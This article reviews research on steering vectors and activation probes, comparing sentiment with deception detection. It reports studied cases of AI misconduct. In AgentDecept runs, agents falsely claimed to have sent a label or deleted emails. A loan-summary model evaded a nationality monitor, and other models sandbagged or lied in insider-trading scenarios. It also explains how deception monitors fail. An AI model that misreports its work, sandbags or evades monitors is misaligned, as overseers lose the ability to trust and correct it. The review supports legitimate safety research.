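| *d* = 1 | 69% | 60% |
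| *d* = 3 | 93% | 77% |
| *d* = 6 | 99.9% | 93% |

The poor method scores 77 per cent on the concept with *d* = 3, better than the 69 per cent that a perfect method achieves at *d* = 1. At *d* = 6, even the poor method looks excellent. If sentiment is unusually well separated, any method will score higher on it than on most other concepts, and good and bad methods will be hard to tell apart.

### Predicting steerability from activations

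Joschka Braun measured this distance for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, projected the activations onto the line through the two means and calculated

*d*′ = |difference between the means| / √(average of the two variances)

which equals *d* in the illustration. Behaviours with a larger *d*′ had larger steering effects and fewer answers pushed the wrong way.

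Steering also tended to work better when the differences from separate contrast pairs pointed in similar directions. Suppose two pairs give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average, which is the steering vector, is (3, 0), nearly as long as either difference. If the pairs instead give (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is only (1, 0), less than a third as long as either, because most of each difference cancels out. In Braun's data, a typical single difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable.

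Braun also trained two kinds of linear classifier on the activations, and both separated even the hard behaviours almost completely. This is weak evidence that a good direction exists and CAA misses it, because Braun tested the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations used to train them. Each activation in this model has 4,096 dimensions, and with that many, a linear classifier can nearly always separate 1,000 points, even if their labels are random.

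Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this work to six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety, and computed four measures from the activations used to build each vector. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = (length of the steering vector)² / (total variance of the positive examples + total variance of the negative examples)

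With only one dimension, this ratio would be *d*²/2. In a real model, it also counts the spread in every other direction.

| Measure | Correlation with steerability, range over six models |
|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 |
| Average agreement of the pairs with the vector | 0.63 to 0.82 |
| Manifold capacity (how few dimensions suffice to separate the clusters) | 0.47 to 0.76 |
| Intrinsic dimension of the differences | 0.16 to 0.39 |

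Across all models, the signal-to-noise ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76, accounting for about 58 per cent of the variance. The correlation was still 0.74 after the researchers removed average differences between datasets, and also after they removed average differences between layers. The ratio can therefore help researchers choose a layer for a given concept as well as judge which concepts will work.

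Bhattarai and Alhanai then created artificial activations in which they knew the concept's true direction. The signal-to-noise ratio correlated strongly with how well CAA recovered that direction (a rank correlation of 0.91) and was only weakly related to how many other features were active. This suggests that steering fails on poorly separated concepts because the vector points the wrong way. However, the researchers stress that their results are correlations and cover only CAA on multiple-choice questions.

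Part of the correlation may also come from vector length. CAA normally adds the difference between the cluster means without rescaling it, so better separated clusters tend to produce a longer vector, which changes the activations more at the same multiplier. Length can't easily explain why better separation also goes with fewer answers shifting in the wrong direction, but a comparison with all vectors scaled to the same length would be more convincing.

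*Steering Clear* (Krasheninnikov and Krueger, 2024) varied the difficulty of a small artificial classification task. Steering vectors did worse when the task had more features in the same number of dimensions, more attributes to steer at once, or more possible values for the steered attribute. More flexible methods, which transform the activation as well as adding to it, coped with harder tasks if they had enough data, but steering vectors usually did better with little data. The experiment didn't use a language model or simulate superposition, but it gives a reason to expect sentiment to be easy, since sentiment is usually treated as a single attribute with two values.

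Neither Braun's 36 behaviours nor the 38 datasets of Bhattarai and Alhanai include sentiment, so these studies didn't directly measure whether sentiment is better separated than other concepts. Results on sentiment alone don't settle this either, because the apparent separation depends heavily on the model and on how the researcher finds the direction. Two of the probes described earlier reached AUCs of 0.959 and 0.772 on sentences from film reviews, which correspond to *d* values of about 2.5 and 1.1 for normal clusters with equal spread.

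### AxBench and five hundred concepts

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on 500 concepts, at two layers in each of two Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The concepts came from a public list of descriptions of features found by sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split activations into many simpler components. For each concept, a language model wrote texts expressing it, and the researchers used 144 labelled examples for training.

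They tested detection and steering separately. For detection, they calculated the AUC on new texts, including some that used a related word in a different sense. For steering, a language model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero.

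| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Difference in means and the linear probe detected concepts almost equally well, but the probe's direction was less than half as good for steering. A method that detects sentiment or another concept well may therefore still steer badly.

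In Wu and colleagues' steering comparison, prompting scored nearly four times as high as difference in means, but in the IMDB comparison, activation addition changed the sentiment of reviews more often than prompting did. The different concepts may explain part of the difference, but Wu and colleagues also tested prompting under more favourable conditions. They used models trained to follow instructions and had another language model write a prompt for each concept. They also penalised steering for ignoring the user's request, which the success rate in the IMDB comparison did not measure.

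AxBench is also biased towards concepts that are easy to detect. Wu and colleagues say its concept list is often skewed towards single tokens and misses more abstract ideas, and a detector based on simple word counts reached an AUC of 0.914. They report averages over all 500 concepts, so the results show how well a method works in general but not where sentiment would rank among the concepts.

### Sentiment beside personality and language features

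*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing whether sentiment is a typical concept. Its benchmark, SteerEval, covers sentiment, personality and language features such as redundancy, each at three levels of detail with eight concepts per level. In sentiment, a level 1 concept is high enthusiasm, a level 2 concept is enthusiasm expressed through celebratory emphasis, and a level 3 concept is use of the word "hooray".

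The researchers steered Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a language model scored the responses for concept, instruction-following and fluency. The table gives the harmonic mean of these scores on a scale from 0 to 4, averaged over the three models, first without steering and then with difference-in-means steering.

| Domain | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
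| Language features | 1.10 → 2.86 | 0.95 → 2.77 | 0.13 → 0.29 |
| Personality | 0.54 → 2.82 | 0.97 → 3.05 | 0.06 → 0.07 |
| Sentiment | 1.32 → 2.69 | 1.15 → 2.56 | 0.00 → 0.03 |

Sentiment had the lowest steered score at every level. At the first two levels it also improved least, partly because the unsteered models already expressed the desired sentiment fairly often. The gaps between domains are small and there are only eight concepts per level, but these results do not suggest that sentiment is unusually easy to steer.

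The results for RePS, a method that trains the steering vector, are less clear. Xu and colleagues report averages of 2.43 for personality, 2.37 for sentiment and 2.25 for language features, but the detailed scores in the same paper average 2.48, 2.22 and 2.25. Sentiment ranks second in the first set and last in the second, just below language features, so it is not the easiest domain in either.

The differences within each domain were much larger. Difference in means worked reasonably well at the first two levels and almost completely failed at the third. A vector could make the model more enthusiastic but could rarely make it write "hooray". Prompting with three examples scored near or above 3 at most levels. Even success on one sentiment target is therefore weak evidence of success on a more specific one.

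SteerEval also defines sentiment more broadly than praise versus criticism. It includes enthusiasm, which is partly a matter of tone, and a vector for enthusiasm may behave differently from one that turns a negative review into a positive one. The benchmark measures how well steering works, not how far apart the activation clusters are.

### Steering in summaries

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) compared sentiment with topic, readability and toxicity in a practical task. They had 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters summarise conversations, news articles and scientific papers, and steered the models with vectors averaged over 100 contrast pairs. They scored each property with automatic tools.

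Sentiment was easy to control. In the smallest Llama model, the average sentiment of news summaries was −0.08 with a neutral prompt. Steering at strengths of 1 and 2 raised it to 0.20 and 0.79, while a prompt asking for an optimistic summary raised it to 0.27. Topic and readability also responded to steering. Toxicity did not rise noticeably until a strength of about 2, and by then the quality of the text was deteriorating. The researchers think this is because developers had trained the models to avoid toxic language.

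Developers don't usually train a model to avoid being cheerful, but they do train against many of the behaviours that safety researchers study. A method that has only been used to steer sentiment therefore hasn't been tested on behaviours the model was trained to avoid.

Sentiment steering also caused damage that a sentiment score would not show. At strengths above 2 in either direction, summaries of all kinds became much worse, and the models began to invent facts that suited the target. For example, a model steered towards positive sentiment sometimes added happy events that were not in the article. Braun and colleagues found invented facts much more often with sentiment than with readability. Readability is mostly about wording, so a model can simplify a text without changing its facts, but it is hard to write a cheerful summary of a sad article without changing what happened. At still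 higher strengths, the models repeated words associated with the target.

Sentiment was about as easy to control as topic and readability and much easier than toxicity, but steering sentiment was more likely than steering readability to make a summary false. Combining steering with a prompt gave the best balance between control and quality in this study. For example, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model reached roughly the same sentiment at a steering strength of about 0.5 with a suitable prompt as at 1.5 without one.

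### A fair minimum test or an unrepresentative best case

One view is that sentiment is a fair minimum test. If a new method can't find or change something that models represent so reliably, there is little point in trying it on a harder concept. If the method does work on sentiment, later failures on other concepts are more informative, because mistakes in the code are a less likely cause.

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) used an easy concept other than sentiment in this way. The researchers asked two models, with about 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, trivia questions, then challenged the answers with remarks such as "Are you sure?" The models replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in just over 40 per cent of cases. The researchers looked for a direction in the activations just before the second answer that predicted whether the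 model would switch.

At first they seemed to have found a direction, with an AUC of 0.81 in a small pilot, but they had scored it on the same examples used to compute it. On questions left out of the computation, the AUC was 0.53, close to guessing. With more data, it reached only 0.58 in one model and 0.55 in the other, well below 0.70, the minimum they had set in advance for a usable direction. In the terms of the earlier illustration, an AUC of 0.58 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.3 and an accuracy of 56 per cent.

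The same procedure perfectly separated prompts with a challenge from prompts without one in both models (AUC 1.000). It can therefore find a direction when a strong one exists, so a bug is unlikely to explain its failure on giving in. Both results came from the same models and code, so success on an easy task predicts little about other tasks. Aamir and Bin Adil acknowledge that the easy task depended largely on the length and format of the prompt. Sentiment would have been a more demanding check, because a method can't detect it from length alone.

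The opposing view is that sentiment is an unrepresentative best case, because the features that make it convenient to test should also make it easier than behaviours such as sycophancy. Practitioners use similar reasoning when they rank concepts by difficulty. steerkit's documentation rates hedging and frequent use of "I" as easy, optimism against pessimism as medium, and truthfulness, deliberate underperformance and power-seeking as hard. It doesn't rate sentiment itself, though optimism is fairly close. These ratings are the toolkit developers' opinions, not measurements.

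The measurements support the first view better than the second, at least for steering. In SteerEval, sentiment was no easier to steer than personality or language features, and in the summaries it was comparable to topic and readability. It seems fairly typical of ordinary text properties. The evidence is much weaker for assistant behaviours, because the studies of them left sentiment out and used multiple-choice questions, whose scores are hard to compare with results on free text. The toxicity result suggests that sentiment could be a misleading guide to anything a model has been trained to avoid.

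A direct test would take fairly little work. Researchers could add a sentiment dataset in the same multiple-choice format to the 38 that Bhattarai and Alhanai used, then calculate its signal-to-noise ratio and steerability in the same six models. Until someone does this, a researcher with a new steering method could calculate the ratio for both sentiment and the concept they want to steer. If the ratio is much lower for that concept, a good result on sentiment is weak evidence that the method will work on it.

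## What success on sentiment says about detecting deception

In the conclusion to their 2023 paper, Tigges and colleagues say their long-term goal is to help detect dangerous computation in language models, such as deception. They call a single "deception direction" "a bit naive", but hope that many of their tools will help find representations of deception, or of knowledge that a model is concealing. Researchers have since applied many of the same tools to deception, with much less reliable results than on sentiment, and their findings support the caution about a single direction.

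### How deception differs from sentiment

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. By this definition, a model is not being deceptive when it is simply mistaken or when it writes something false without trying to mislead anyone.

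| | Sentiment of a review | Strategic deception by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Star ratings, or people who read the text | Someone must work out what the model believed and intended |
| Visible in the text | Usually | Often not, because a lie can read just like a true statement |
| Typical words | Many, such as "awful" | No obvious ones |
| Frequency | Very common | Probably rare in ordinary use |
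| Depends on the model's beliefs and aims | No | Yes |
| Reason for the model to hide it | None | Yes, because deception fails if someone notices it |

Readers can easily tell that a fake hotel review is positive, but the text may give no sign that the writer never visited the hotel. According to *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), people are bad at detecting deception, so correct labels are hard to get. The researchers who built the first sizeable dataset for the task avoided this problem by paying people to describe hotel stays they had only imagined.

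### Why nobody has good labels

Researchers can pay people to write lies, but requesting lies from a language model works less well, because it is often unclear whether a model that produces a falsehood is trying to deceive anyone. Smith and colleagues describe three ways a deception label can be wrong.

Misleading behaviour may be a habit. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has misled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door. Smith and colleagues discuss a similar case, a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the other nationalities more critically, which the monitor did not catch. The model may have planned to hide its reasons, but Smith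 and colleagues think a simple learned habit is more likely because the training task was so narrow.

The model may also be playing a part. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model is a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but wrote its reply as a scene from a novel, with lines such as "I snap to attention". When asked who would most probably write prompts like those in MASK, it often named an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer. If the model treats the exchange as fiction, it is not trying to fool the person who typed the prompt.

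Finally, the prompt may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have this effect, so obedience alone does not explain the result. A researcher who labelled "I am Qwen" as a lie might be training a probe on honest answers mislabelled as lies.

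Researchers can often learn what a model believes by asking the same question in several ways. This fails when the model is maintaining a lie, because it may lie in those answers too. Current models often make little effort to hide what they are doing. When a user said that a correct answer would help them build a bioweapon, Gemma 3 27B frequently gave a wrong answer and then explained that it had done so deliberately. Such examples can't show whether a probe would detect a lie the model was trying to conceal.

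Smith and colleagues also consider ways around the problem. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and if this reasoning includes a plan to deceive, the answer can clearly be labeled deceptive. But a researcher who relies on this reasoning will label as honest any deception the model doesn't write out. Another option is to implant a known false belief by training a model on invented documents, but the model doesn't always adopt the belief, and checking whether it did brings back the original difficulty.

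### Looking for truth without labels

If nobody can label what a model believes, a method that needs no labels is attractive. In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed one called contrast-consistent search (CCS). They made two copies of each question, *x*⁺ and *x*⁻, which ended in opposite answers. They then trained a linear probe *p*, with outputs between 0 and 1, to minimise

loss = [*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

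The first term is small when the two outputs add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its opposite should. The second keeps the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Burns and colleagues thought that few features other than knowledge would fit this pattern. The method did well in one of their tests, which used the IMDB reviews with "positive" and "negative" as the opposite answers.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that this success was weak evidence that the probe had found knowledge. Let *h* be any property that is either 0 or 1 for each review, such as whether it has an even number of words. Suppose the probe gives *p*(*x*⁺) = *h* and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h*. The first term of the loss is then (*h* − *h*)² = 0. The second is also zero, because either *h* or 1 − *h* must be zero. A probe that detects only whether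 the word count is even could therefore achieve zero loss. The proof does not establish which probe training will find.

To test this, Farquhar and colleagues randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each IMDB prompt. They used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and trained CCS 50 times from different random starting points. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, no better than guessing. In many of the runs, CCS instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. Two simpler methods without labels, 2-means and principal components, did the same.

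Farquhar and colleagues then tried a more realistic distraction. The new prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whom everyone copies, and included a randomly chosen opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive." All three methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may not represent her opinion itself. Each prompt contained "positive" or "negative" twice, once as Alice's view and once as the answer, so a probe that detected whether the two words matched would give the same results.

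In another experiment, the examples in the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers whenever a text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. The prompt did not state her answer to the final question. When that question was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes still predicted the wrong answer she would have given, though they did fairly well on other topics. The simpler methods mostly gave the correct answer here.

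A logistic regression trained with labels worked well in all these experiments, so the model still represented the sentiment of the reviews. The methods without labels found whichever feature was most prominent. Researchers can fix this for sentiment by using labels, but they lack labels for a model's beliefs.

In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) added checks to CCS and tested 16 models on pairs of harmful and harmless statements, some of which differed only in the word "not". As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". This lowered the scores of the models that had consistently separated the two kinds of statement, as expected if their probes responded to the negation. The control helps rule out a surface cue, but it doesn't show whether a probe has found the model's own view or one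 that the model attributes to someone else.

### Probes trained on instructed lies

Most recent deception probes take their labels from instructions. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). The model receives a simple factual statement as its own reply, once after being told to pretend to be an honest person and once after being told to pretend to be a deceptive one. A logistic regression learns to tell from the activations which instruction preceded the statement. The researchers leave out the last five tokens of the reply so that the probe cannot just detect whether the statement is true.

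In the original tests, the probe had an AUC above 0.96 on datasets such as insider trading and sandbagging. In the first, a model playing a trading bot can lie to its manager about using an illegal tip, and in the second, a model deliberately does badly on a test. Natarajan and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten datasets. The table compares this probe with the best probe for each dataset, which they picked in hindsight from probes trained with instructions about particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing and concealment.

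| Dataset | Standard probe (AUC) | Best probe in hindsight (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game (explicit instruction to lie) | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, doubling down on known facts | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Mean of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The standard probe was nearly perfect when the model had been told to lie, the setting the researchers had trained the probe on. On sandbagging it was close to chance. On the known facts from MASK it did worse than chance, usually scoring honest replies as more deceptive than deceptive ones. When Natarajan and colleagues used held-out examples to choose a single probe for all ten datasets, the mean AUC rose only to 0.721.

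Probes trained directly on each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contain something that separates honest from deceptive replies in almost every dataset, though some of it may be a quirk of how the dataset was made. But they seem to lack a single direction that works for all ten. Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6 per cent of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7 per cent for the choice of layer. For sentiment, five methods found broadly similar directions in the smallest GPT-2 model, though Tigges and colleagues did not vary their film template nearly as much.

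These probes also raise false alarms. Natarajan and colleagues report that earlier versions often flagged fiction and role-play as deceptive. According to one analysis they cite, such probes mainly separated recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction. Single words can cause errors in sentiment probes too, but a researcher can check those probes against the reviews' star ratings.

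Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, investigated why probes transfer poorly. They trained a probe on role-play scenarios in Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on three other datasets. It reached an AUC of 0.874 on one insider trading test, 0.706 on another and 0.606 on sandbagging. When they restricted the probe to 8 to 15 well-chosen principal components of the training activations, still training only on role-play, it reached 0.929 on the harder insider trading test and 0.832 on sandbagging.

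So a direction that transfers seems to exist, but Yoo and Skapars had used labels from the new datasets to choose the components. They also tried choosing components without those labels, by having a language model describe each one and rate how well it would generalise. This raised the AUC to 0.881 on insider trading but only to 0.662 on sandbagging. The components that mattered most to the original probe were generally not the ones that transferred, which suggests that the probe had relied heavily on features specific to role-play.

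*Rift* (2026) gives a more hopeful result. A probe trained on Qwen models detected deception in Phi-3 and SmolLM2, which belong to two other model families. Probes also transferred between languages, and between role-play and a "bluff game" in which the model had to make the user believe something false. The paper concludes that deception has a partly shared linear signature. But in both formats the model was told to mislead someone, so the probes may have detected the effect of that instruction. This would fit the near-perfect score on the convincing game and the poor score on sandbagging.

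Sparse autoencoders have also had mixed results. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), their features failed to detect lies in a game but showed some clear patterns in insider trading scenarios. But the researchers had sorted the insider trading replies by whether the model made the trade, identified it without making it, or refused. Anyone could see this by reading the replies, so we learn little from this success about detecting hidden deception.

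### Agents whose reports contradict their actions

Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that act as well as talk, because researchers can then compare what a model did with what it claimed. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) did this with agents that carried out everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and music apps. It used 477 versions of these tasks with added pressure, such as a corrupted file or a notice threatening the agent's future use. In one task, the agent had to forward a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user that it was unreadable. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher for completing the task.

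A language model compared each agent's reports with the record of its actions. It judged 24.8 per cent of the runs by Gemini 3.1 Pro to be deceptive, 1.7 per cent of those by GPT-6 Astra, and none of the 472 by Claude Opus 5. These labels are much more reliable than those from role-play, but they identify misleading reports without establishing intent. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of its quota, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible email thread. It may have been deceptive or just careless.

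Zhang and colleagues then trained probes on these labels, with some synthetic examples added. On real Gemini runs, 37 with a false claim and 295 without, the probe for false claims had an AUC of 0.979. This looks as good as most sentiment probes, but the probe's usefulness depends on how many false alarms people will accept:

| False alarms per neutral turn | Runs with a false claim that the probe caught |
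|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% |
| 5% | 100% |

At the strictest setting, it caught only 7 of the 37 runs. The average run in the benchmark had 16 turns, so the share of honest runs with at least one false alarm could be higher than the rates in the table.

The researchers trained the probe on the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it read the finished transcripts, rather than on Gemini's own activations. The transcripts included the results of each action, so the text often contained evidence that a claim was false. Such a probe could be very useful for monitoring agents. But it is closer to sentiment probing than to reading the intentions of the model that made the claim, and it would miss a lie that nothing in the transcript contradicts.

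### When deception is rare

Researchers usually test sentiment probes on datasets with about as many positive as negative texts. A deception monitor would have to find a few deceptive replies among a great many honest ones. Suppose it catches 95 per cent of deceptive replies and correctly passes 95 per cent of honest ones, and that one reply in 1,000 is deceptive. Out of 100,000 replies, 100 are deceptive, and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also flags 5 per cent of the 99,900 honest replies, which is 4,995. The precision, or the share of flagged replies that really are deceptive, is

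95 / (95 + 4,995) = 1.9%

The monitor would be wrong about 98 per cent of the replies it flagged. The next table shows how precision changes with the share of deceptive replies, for this monitor and for one with far fewer false alarms. Both catch 95 per cent of deceptive replies.

| Share of replies that are deceptive | Precision with 5% false alarms | Precision with 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
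| 50% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 25% | 86% | 99.7% |
| 1% | 16% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 49% |

A benchmark like AgentDecept, which puts agents under pressure so that some of them deceive, will therefore make a monitor look much more precise than it would be in ordinary use. One in 1,000 is only an example, because nobody knows the true rate. Smith and colleagues think it quite possible that current models never deceive strategically in natural settings.

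A monitor with low precision can still be useful as a filter. In the example, it reduces 100,000 replies to 5,090 and keeps 95 of the 100 deceptive ones. If a second monitor checks those 5,090, is equally accurate, and makes mistakes unrelated to the first one's, about 340 replies remain, of which 90 are deceptive, and precision rises to 27 per cent. Two probes trained on similar role-play data would probably make many of the same mistakes, so combining them would help much less.

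### A property of the text or a state of the model

A reader can judge a text's sentiment from its words. But whether a statement is deceptive depends on the speaker's state, so two models could write the same false sentence, one by mistake and the other as a lie. A probe can distinguish these cases only if the activations contain information that the words don't.

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, showed that activations can carry such information about valence. They made a steering vector from the difference between passages about good states, such as contentment, and bad ones, such as dread. An unsteered model then wrote 12 short passages about visits to two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". The researchers ran the passages through the model again, adding the vector only during those about one zone. They then switched the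 steering off and asked the model which zone it wanted to continue in.

The visible text was identical in every condition. Only the keys and values stored for the earlier tokens differed. Berg and Kaiser measured the model's preference as

margin = log P(steered zone) − log P(other zone)

and compared it with the margin for the same text without steering. In the model OLMo-2-32B, positive steering made the model favour the steered zone and negative steering made it favour the other one. Stronger steering had a larger effect, while random vectors of the same size had much smaller effects. When the researchers asked which zone the model would rather avoid, the effect reversed, so the steering had not merely made the name of one zone more likely as an answer.

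The effect was robust in five of the seven models tested, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B. In OLMo, the effect was nearly absent before the model was trained to follow instructions and emerged mainly during preference training with DPO. The valence direction hardly changed during this training, so a probe could have found it before the model used it much in its choices.

A sentiment classifier given only the text would have missed all of this, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to detect hidden states. But Berg and Kaiser created the hidden state themselves, so they knew exactly when it was present and how strong, and nobody can yet add an intention to deceive with the same confidence.

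It is also unclear whose state the vector represented. Berg and Kaiser rewrote the passages so that a person called Maya, rather than the model, visited the zones. In the three models they tested, steering Maya's visits changed the model's choice about as much as steering its own visits (1.08, 1.01 and 0.99 times as much). Steering also changed the model's prediction of what Sam, who had never been to either zone, would choose. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the valence attached mainly to the zone, where it could influence anyone's choice. A deception detector has to make the distinction missing here, between the model's own state and someone else's, because a model can represent a character's lie or a user's false belief without lying itself.

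Anthropic's work on emotions raises the same question. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues found representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026). According to the summary in *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), the main axes of these representations are close to valence and arousal, and steering along them changes the model's preferences and how often it misbehaves. The model represents the current speaker's emotions separately from the other speaker's, but the directions for the current speaker overlap with those from third-person stories.

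These directions affect what the model does, but they may partly reflect which words appear in the text. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the method for finding emotion directions with new stories, whose writer was not allowed to name the emotion. Averaged word vectors, which ignore context, reproduced most of the evidence that a probe can read the emotion. Directions from the stories beat directions from the emotion words alone by only 0.04 to 0.13 AUC. Desperate characters, for example, tend to appear near words about debt or arrest. Word cues are a familiar problem in sentiment probing, and they can mislead researchers even about concepts that sound much more like inner states.

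### What does carry over from sentiment

The failure of CCS is the strongest argument for starting with sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues knew the correct label of every review, so they could see that the probes were following Alice's opinion. If they had tested the method only on a model's hidden beliefs, they would have had no correct labels to check the probes against, and they might have mistaken a probe that tracked a character's opinion for a lie detector.

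General methods also work for new concepts, as long as researchers have labels for them. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) trained predictors on every layer of a model and combined them. The same approach could steer the rating in a product review and detect hallucinations, toxic text and untruthful statements. With Llama-3.1-8B, it identified hallucinations with 93.8 per cent accuracy on one benchmark, where GPT-4o scored 65.2 per cent when asked directly. On another, the two scored similarly, at 68.4 and 66.9 per cent. The researchers trained new predictors for each concept, so these results support reusing the procedure, not reusing a direction found for a different concept. Hallucination also differs from deception because it need not involve any intention to mislead.

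Many precautions from sentiment work are just as useful for deception, including a word-count baseline and a comparison with random directions. Since models store sentiment at commas, a deception probe should probably not look only at the false words. Natarajan and colleagues average over most of the reply, and Yoo and Skapars average over all of it. Checking the code on a known result is also good practice. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced an existing deception probe on a Llama model before training probes on Chinese models that censor some topics.

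Smith and colleagues accept that detectors trained on simple lies might work on strategic deception, and they compare this possibility to the surprising success of steering vectors made from a single pair of prompts. But they object that nobody can currently test it. Turner and colleagues could read the output to see that "Love" minus "Hate" worked, whereas a researcher whose probe flags a reply as deceptive needs another way to check whether it was.
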